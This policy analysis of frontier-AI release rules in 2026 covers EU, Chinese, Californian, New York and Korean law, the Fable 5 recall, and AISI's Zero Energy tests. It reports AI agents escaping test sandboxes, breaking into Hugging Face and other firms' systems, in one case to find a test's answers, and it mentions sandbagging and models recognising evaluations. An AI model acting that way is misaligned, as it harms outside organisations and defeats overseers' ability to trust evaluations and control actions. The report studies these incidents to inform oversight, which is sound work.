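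CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as going "far beyond current industry practices" and expected it to improve safety if enough companies adopted it. Most leading Western developers have adopted it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that went far beyond the AI Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

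Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, but it must still show by other means that it complies with the law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta's refusal shows that companies can decline to sign, so the US administration's accusation that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign is too strong. But the code is voluntary only in that a company may choose how to prove that it meets a legal duty.

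### The Commission's powers

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, restrict models' access to the market, and evaluate models without the developer's invitation, which METR needed at Anthropic. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' actions.

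In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must have preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The developer does not need official approval before release, as it would under a licensing system. It is uncertain how far the Commission could use this power in practice before a model's first release, because the full model report may arrive on release day or later, and a developer could argue that the Act does not yet apply to a model it is still testing.

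The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for refusing access or giving misleading information as for breaking the substantive rules. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. California's penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the state counts as large, so bad publicity may deter these companies more than the penalty does.

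The Commission has modest capacity to use these powers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts supports them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### The first inquiries and the research exemption

The first enforcement effort concerns models being tested. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests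 covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October.

This sequence slightly supports the case for binding rules, because after a request that companies were free to ignore, the office could make another backed by fines. It is not public whether the second set of answers was fuller than the first.

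On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced a formal case against either developer.

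The companies have a serious legal defence. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission therefore has no authority over incidents during testing.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this reading, since it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The reference to development would have little purpose if nothing that happened during development could matter under the Act. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a live company is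 certainly acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather data, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape.

The lawyers probably have the better reading for a model that was never on the market. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model, or an earlier version of it, was already on the market when the test happened. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a code that covers development before and after release and gives them five days to report a serious cyberattack involving one of their models. The code they voluntarily signed may therefore cover conduct that the statute behind it does not.

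### Filing in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Most public chatbots fit that description. Because the requirement depends on the kind of service, a small model can face the same procedure as a frontier one.

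China formally requires a filing rather than a licence, but provincial officials test the model, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, must accept the filing before the service opens. If the regulator does not respond, the company has to wait, which it would not have to do under Beier and MacCarthy's proposal.

A 2024 technical standard sets out what the assessment involves. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse almost everything. The risks include subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. Much less of the standard deals with loss of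 human control or help with weapons, which concern most supporters of frontier rules.

By the end of 2024, China's regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. DeepSeek and Alibaba built internationally competitive models under this system, so a country can require approval before release and still have a strong AI industry. No one knows how much faster that industry would have grown without the requirement. The Chinese system is only weak evidence that a regulator could approve frontier models for safety in a reasonable time, because officials can check for banned content with a list of questions, and the government decides which answers are acceptable. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists, who may disagree about the result.

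China's approval rule exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Most release-based rules elsewhere also exempt internal use.

### Disclosure in California, New York and South Korea

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to follow a published framework for catastrophic risk and to publish a report on that risk by the time they release a model. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also forbids developers to make materially false statements about that risk and protects employees who report dangers. These provisions matter because no official checks a model before release, so an employee may be the only person in a position to notice that a company's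 reassuring report is false.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law by prohibiting developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended law still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

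Under the lost provision, each developer would have judged the risk for itself, without needing a licence, and faced a lawsuit if it judged badly. Negotiators still dropped it, which suggests that American states can agree on disclosure far more easily than on any legal standard for refusing a release.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places duties on frontier models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for managing safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not make release depend on the ministry's response. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and the maximum fine would be trivial for any company able to train such a model.

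### A binding treaty without a release rule

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, but it is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must first ratify it, including at least three of the organisation's member states. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not a member state. In October 2026 the EU was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have ratified. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but China has not signed.

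Parties have chosen different approaches to private companies, according to the declarations collected by the Council of Europe. Unlike Norway, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", while the EU will meet its obligation through the AI Act. Ratification was therefore what Downs and colleagues call a shallow commitment for the EU in this area, because the act already bound the companies concerned.

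The convention lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. As worded, this research exemption is somewhat narrower than the AI Act's. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's records during a test might fall under the convention even if the company never meant to release the model.

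The convention requires parties to adopt measures to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. It does not regulate the release of frontier models. It sets no threshold of computing power or capability, and it creates no authority to receive notifications or test results. The negotiators were writing a human rights treaty for all kinds of AI, including software that a welfare office might use, so a duty designed for a handful of developers would have fitted it badly. The convention shows that states can agree on a binding AI treaty, but it is poor evidence that they could agree on binding conditions for release.

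### Costs, delays and the 16-month postponement

The best-known estimate of compliance costs under the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, rather than frontier models. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's value. This estimate is little help in predicting a frontier developer's costs, which are likely to come mainly from specialists' time and any delay to a release.

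The code itself requires very little waiting. A company with no framework has to confirm that it has adopted one two weeks before release, but a company that already has a framework can prepare the rest of its paperwork while it tests the model. Delay comes from the tests and any safeguards the company adds as a result, many of which a careful developer would have used anyway.

Companies have held products back from Europe. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, because of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The next month Meta withheld a model that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment and complaining mainly about data protection law. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, it excluded the EU but also the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent of the AI Act.

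All three decisions came before the act's duties on general-purpose models applied, so they are poor evidence of how burdensome those duties are. They do show that a company facing several digital laws may respond to the combined legal risk. Such delays are a loss to European users, but they also reduce the company's sales, which gives it a reason to comply with a rule if it can do so cheaply.

The clearest sign of strain is the postponement of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. More than 40 large businesses had petitioned the EU to "stop the clock". Their request had some merit, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The same amendments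 also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

The rules for frontier models narrowly avoided this delay. The code was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Rules for a few large developers may be easier to launch on time than rules for thousands of suppliers, though an international testing standard would also need the support of governments with opposing interests.

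### Evidence on safety

Western frontier developers signed the EU's code and continued to sell models in Europe, and they have stayed in California, where SB 53 has been in force for almost a year. This answers the objection that companies could not comply with binding rules or would leave, but only for duties to assess, report and publish. It does not show that companies would tolerate needing a licence from an authority that took months to decide.

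There is much less evidence that the laws have made anyone safer. Most large developers had safety frameworks before the laws required them, so the fact that they have them now is little evidence of the laws' effect. The escapes of summer 2026 happened when the EU's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. This suggests that duties work poorly without enforcement, but it doesn't show whether enforced duties would work.

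A more useful sign would be a release that a company delayed, or a safeguard it added, because of a legal duty. Outsiders may struggle to find one, since EU model reports go to the AI Office in full but the public gets a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires developers to publish more but has less demanding rules for the assessment itself. Researchers could compare how long the same developers tested their models before and after August 2026, if the AI Office released the dates. They would still have to separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of the escapes, which also gave every developer reason to test more carefully.

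### Conflicting rules or similar documents?

Developers complain that they must follow different rules in every jurisdiction, and some of the differences are real. The EU and California set different computing thresholds and deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the EU's code, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyberattack, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. California generally allows fifteen days but requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

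The definitions of a reportable incident cause more trouble than the reporting deadlines. An agent that hacks an outside company without injuring anyone could fall under the EU's five-day rule. California counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though it also counts cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers would therefore have to analyse the same event separately under each set of rules.

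A company can still comply with most of these rules together, for example by reporting every incident by the earliest deadline and applying its framework to every model above the lower threshold. The documents also overlap heavily. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU's code, but also on SB 53 and the common elements of companies' existing policies. The complaint is therefore a better argument for common forms and definitions than against binding rules.

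China is a harder case because its rules require models to refuse political questions that developers elsewhere would want them to answer. China and Western governments could hardly accept each other's approvals as proof of safety unless they first separated tests for dangerous capabilities from tests of political content.

SB 53 contains a small example of mutual recognition. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply with the state rule by meeting the federal one. The provision covers only incident reports and only US federal rules, so a report filed with EU regulators would not count.

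## Releases held back, blocked or preceded by harm in 2026

Few laws make a developer wait before releasing a frontier model, so the handling of risky models has depended mostly on developers' judgement and existing government powers. Three episodes between April and August 2026 tested both. They can expose gaps in promises and rules, but they are too few and too dramatic to show how often releases go wrong. A release that went well, or that a developer quietly delayed, would not have made the news. Most of the facts come from the companies involved, and the US government has kept much of its own evidence secret.

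### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April but did not release it to the public. In the model's system card, a published account of its abilities and tests, Anthropic said that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because that ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break in, Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

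Anthropic gave access through a programme described in its *Claude Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a rival frontier developer. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. The company later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It still sells its Mythos models only to vetted organisations and offers the public a version with stronger safeguards, called Fable.

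No published commitment required any of this. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic had concluded in its assessment under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* took the footnote to mean that the model posed a specific threat that the policy was not written to cover. Others saw it as a failure of the policy. On either reading, if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, an auditor checking its conduct against the framework would probably have found no violation.

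Anthropic's staff had the model well before its partners did. They began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems, the first such review Anthropic had arranged. In a later risk report, Anthropic described the model as "used heavily" inside the company for coding and other work.

Some observers suspected a marketing exercise. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 warnings about GPT-2, a text generator that the company at first withheld and that soon looked harmless beside its successors. An outside test gives Anthropic's warning more support than OpenAI's ever had. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step simulated attack on a company network used by Britain's AI Security Institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

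Competitors caught up quickly. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered a model adapted for cyber defence to thousands of vetted defenders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's simulated attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, two successes and three are practically the same result. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave vetted defenders a more permissive version. Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders about a month's head start before a model of similar ability went on general sale.

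Caution does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, while it was still withholding its best model from most customers. A valuation has many causes, and the example covers only one company over a few weeks, but it is weak evidence against the claim that a careful developer loses its position.

### Executive Order 14409 and the June directive

The US government's first formal response to models of this kind was a voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" by testing their hacking abilities against classified benchmarks. Developers may then offer the government 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, before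 the model goes to other trusted partners, whom officials may help to choose. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Agencies had until 1 August to write the definition and the framework, so neither existed when the government first wanted to stop a model.

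That happened ten days after the order. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
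| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to customers the government has cleared |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Its directive covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

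According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. The administration feared that hostile actors could do the same. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that it was particularly concerned about Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies.

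Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and exposed nothing specific to Fable 5. It tested older and weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. It argued that a rule requiring developers to withdraw a model whenever somebody finds a narrow jailbreak would stop all frontier releases, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every such jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and ran the comparisons itself. It says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong, but the government has published no technical case of its own, so outsiders cannot check either side.

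The company repeated its view that government should have the power to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

#### Customers and allies

Users lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Few businesses had previously had to check which of their staff could lawfully use office software, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for the law firm's clients, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality.

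American organisations regained access first. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Glasswing's international partners when Fable 5 returned. Foreign defenders who had relied on the model to find flaws in their software therefore waited longest, even though an attack on a European bank or hospital would not have served American interests.

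Some European lawmakers called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed why the EU needed its own AI. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out that the US government was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while barring the British from its best models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The episode could make a later agreement harder to reach, because a country that fears losing access overnight has more reason to build its own frontier models.

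#### A recall without a standing rule

The directive recalled Fable 5 after it had been on sale for three days. No government rule had required Anthropic to get approval before launch. Officials could have raised concerns earlier, since Anthropic said it had spent the weeks before launch working with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. The government learned of the Amazon researchers' technique only afterwards.

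Anthropic could recall the model because it runs the model on servers it controls or rents. No evidence has appeared that an attacker used the model to do damage during those three days.

The government also acted alone, and did not have to say what standard the model had failed, hear Anthropic first or try a milder remedy, such as setting a deadline to fix the problem while the model stayed in use. When it lifted the controls, it set general terms. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

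Anthropic's side of the settlement was more specific. It added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. These promises are voluntary in form, but Anthropic could lose its best products if it breaks them, a penalty that most voluntary commitments lack. Nobody has published what would count as a breach.

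Without published criteria, observers could not agree on the government's motive. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and some people in the industry saw the directive as further punishment. Ball said he could not tell whether the motive was punishment or an extreme concern for national security. Others blamed the company, which had spent two months describing its models as too dangerous for general release. Bove cited a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If the report is correct, the government made a request before it issued the directive, but the public never saw the reasons for either.

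In late June the administration made a similar request to OpenAI, this time before release. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers for GPT-5.6 first needed government clearance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). General release followed about two weeks after the limited one.

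OpenAI agreed to this review two weeks after its main competitor had lost two products, so its consent is poor evidence of what a developer would do without pressure. The episode is more useful as evidence about delay, because the review worked much like a licence and took two weeks. A government can therefore review a frontier model fairly quickly when the developer lends its own staff. But this review covered one model and had the White House's full attention, so it is weak evidence of how a permanent office would cope with a dozen.

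The framework the order had promised did little to reduce the confusion. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials presented it to selected companies in early August but did not let them photograph or scan it. Companies were therefore relying partly on memory to know what the government wanted. The final version also had no process for public incident reporting, Axios reported. A commentator in Lawfare, a legal publication, cited the law scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that using export controls in this way raises serious due process problems.

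### Escapes from test environments

In July, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, models got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know which model the agent was using. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of the model OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

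OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one team noticed a model accessing the internet without authorisation in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognise the significance of this behaviour. The company had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests, and its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these tests either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

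OpenAI paused part of the training of its next models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it said came at significant cost. No law required the pause, so this is an example of voluntary restraint by a company racing its competitors, though it came after the harm.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incident was in April. The models were told that the tests were not connected to the internet, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the tests online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that one of the three models involved was an internal research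 model not intended for general release. It was the newest of the three and the only one that stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from so few incidents.

Voluntary disclosure worked better in these cases than a cynic might have expected. OpenAI's statement is the weaker example, because Hugging Face had already gone public and investigators might eventually have traced the attack. But the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing until it told them, so it could probably have kept quiet.

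OpenAI may also have had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all use California's definition of a critical safety incident. Because the breach injured nobody, it would qualify only if the models deceived their developer, and it is unclear whether they deceived OpenAI or merely used every means available. Arnold and Llerena, both legal researchers, think the duty to report should not depend on a developer first establishing that an incident was serious, because officials need the report to find that out.

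The timing of events in July weakens the case for relying on checks at release. The government finished testing GPT-5.6 on about 8 July, and within a week GPT-5.6 Sol was taking part in an intrusion during an OpenAI test. That test ran without the public product's safeguards, so the intrusion does not show that officials were wrong to clear the model. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public product's instructions and software. A review before release examines the version with safeguards, but the developer's staff may be running a more dangerous version or a stronger model internally.

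Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, members of Congress from both parties introduced two bills, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down certain powerful systems and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would require risk management, independent audits and incident reports. The requirements in both bills could apply before a model is released, which suggests that some legislators had recognized that harm can occur before release.

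### What a release rule would have changed

A legal duty to publish would have changed little for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic published a long system card anyway. Licensing could have mattered more, because a regulator could have held OpenAI to the same conditions when its model reached similar ability a few weeks later. Anthropic gave its model to a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI gave its model to thousands of defenders and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse by everyone else. Nobody has shown which approach protected more software, so a regulator choosing between them in April would have been guessing. This supports the argument that companies should try different methods before any becomes compulsory.

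The model stayed off the market because Anthropic's management chose to withhold it, not because of any commitment. Other managers with the same safety framework could have chosen to sell it, so the decision is weaker support for voluntary commitments than it seems.

A licensing requirement would probably not have stopped the release of Fable 5 either. The regulator would have seen the results of the same weeks of testing and would very likely have approved the launch on 9 June. Three days later it would have had to decide, as the Commerce Department did, whether a newly found weakness justified withdrawing a product in use. A pre-deployment rule therefore also needs criteria for suspending a model after deployment and a chance for the developer to respond. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help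 with, how easy they are to use and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A common scale would not have removed the disagreement, but it would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about.

The escapes are the hardest case for a rule tied to release, because OpenAI's prototype was never going to be released and so the rule would not have applied to it. In the commentary *Helen Toner*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called internal use an "enormous blind spot" in policy. She compared AI companies with laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where regulators oversee what happens inside as well as what leaves.

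A stricter release rule could even have made such incidents more likely. The models escaped during tests of dangerous capabilities, which supporters of pre-deployment rules want developers to run. Developers usually switch off safeguards for these tests to see how much harm a model could do. A treaty that required every frontier developer to run more of these tests would also need to set security standards for test environments and apply those standards to outside testers, since Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding between the company and a contractor.

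Toner proposes that developers regularly run their current pre-release tests on their best internal models, perhaps every quarter, whether or not they plan to release anything. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports, partly because companies are tempted to rush assessments that are due before a launch. They warn, however, that if a law requires companies to report their assessments but sets no minimum for them, the least careful company will have the least to report. California's rule on summaries of internal risk has this weakness.

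Enforcing such a duty would be difficult because internal use leaves few traces outside the company. Hugging Face found the intrusion because it was the victim and had a capable security team. Even with full access to the records, Anthropic took about three months to discover the first of its incidents.

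## What testing before release can detect

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would have to rely mostly on tests, as does a company that has promised to hold back a dangerous model. Much of the public evidence on how well these tests work comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

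### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Each part of a pre-deployment evaluation can mislead in its own way.

| Kind of test | What testers do | Worrying result | Why a reassuring result may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Set dangerous tasks, usually with safeguards off | The model completes them | The testers allowed too little time or computing power, or the model underperformed on purpose |
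| Behaviour | Give the model work and watch whether it respects its limits | It deceives people or exceeds its instructions | The model recognised the test |
| Safeguards | Try to get forbidden help from the version the public will use | They get it | A more skilled or patient attacker might succeed |

A regulator needs all of these measurements, because a model that can break into networks may be acceptable to release if its safeguards hold and it doesn't attack anyone unprompted.

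In each row, the worrying result is easier to trust than the reassuring one. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools. This complicates licensing, which relies on reassuring results.

### Access, time and what happens to the results

Outside testers depend on what developers give them. AISI is a trusted partner of several companies and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, as its *Incident Report* explains.

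Running a test can take only days. AISI examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). But the simulated company network used in that test had taken five months to design, build and secure. An access period like the 30 days in the US voluntary scheme is therefore long enough to run an existing test, but probably too short to develop one for an unexpected danger.

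AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. AISI can report its findings to the developer and the public, but it has no power to stop a release.

AISI cannot require developers to submit their models for testing. According to Manx Radio, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI before release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a second refusal by Anthropic and reports that OpenAI might also withhold models. OpenAI did provide GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its cooperation had not ended. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier testing, according to the Prime Minister's Office, but the money does not give the institute a right of access, so it could still be left with nothing to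 test.

*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government has not published its framework for evaluating frontier models. Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train a model to pass tests they had seen. But outsiders cannot judge how often a secret test is wrong, and other countries would have little reason to accept its results.

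### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network. It has stronger defences than earlier networks of this kind and, unlike them, no weakness planted for models to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median time of about 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

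These differences are too large to be luck. A model that succeeded three times in four would have about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The result also agrees with OpenAI's own ratings, which put GPT-5.6 Sol below the "Critical" level for hacking and GPT-6.2 Astra at that level. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Capability tests can therefore distinguish between models that differ in a way a regulator would care about.

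The result is weaker evidence of what members of the public could do with these models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran without their safeguards against hacking. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy by then, so the results cannot show whether Anthropic's or Google's models are more or less dangerous.

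Zero Energy may not stay useful for long. Two models now succeed every time, so only speed and cost separate them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer. Something similar happened to ExploitBench, a public hacking test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A treaty that named a particular test and pass mark could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

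### Why a failed attempt proves little

Long simulated attacks are expensive to run, so testers often have only about ten attempts to judge whether a model can do a dangerous task. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten about one time in twenty, and an attacker could keep trying until it succeeded.

Test results also depend on how much computing power the testers let a model use on each task. Standard tests cap it, and AISI found that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. An official who set a low cap to save money could approve a model that would have failed under a higher one.

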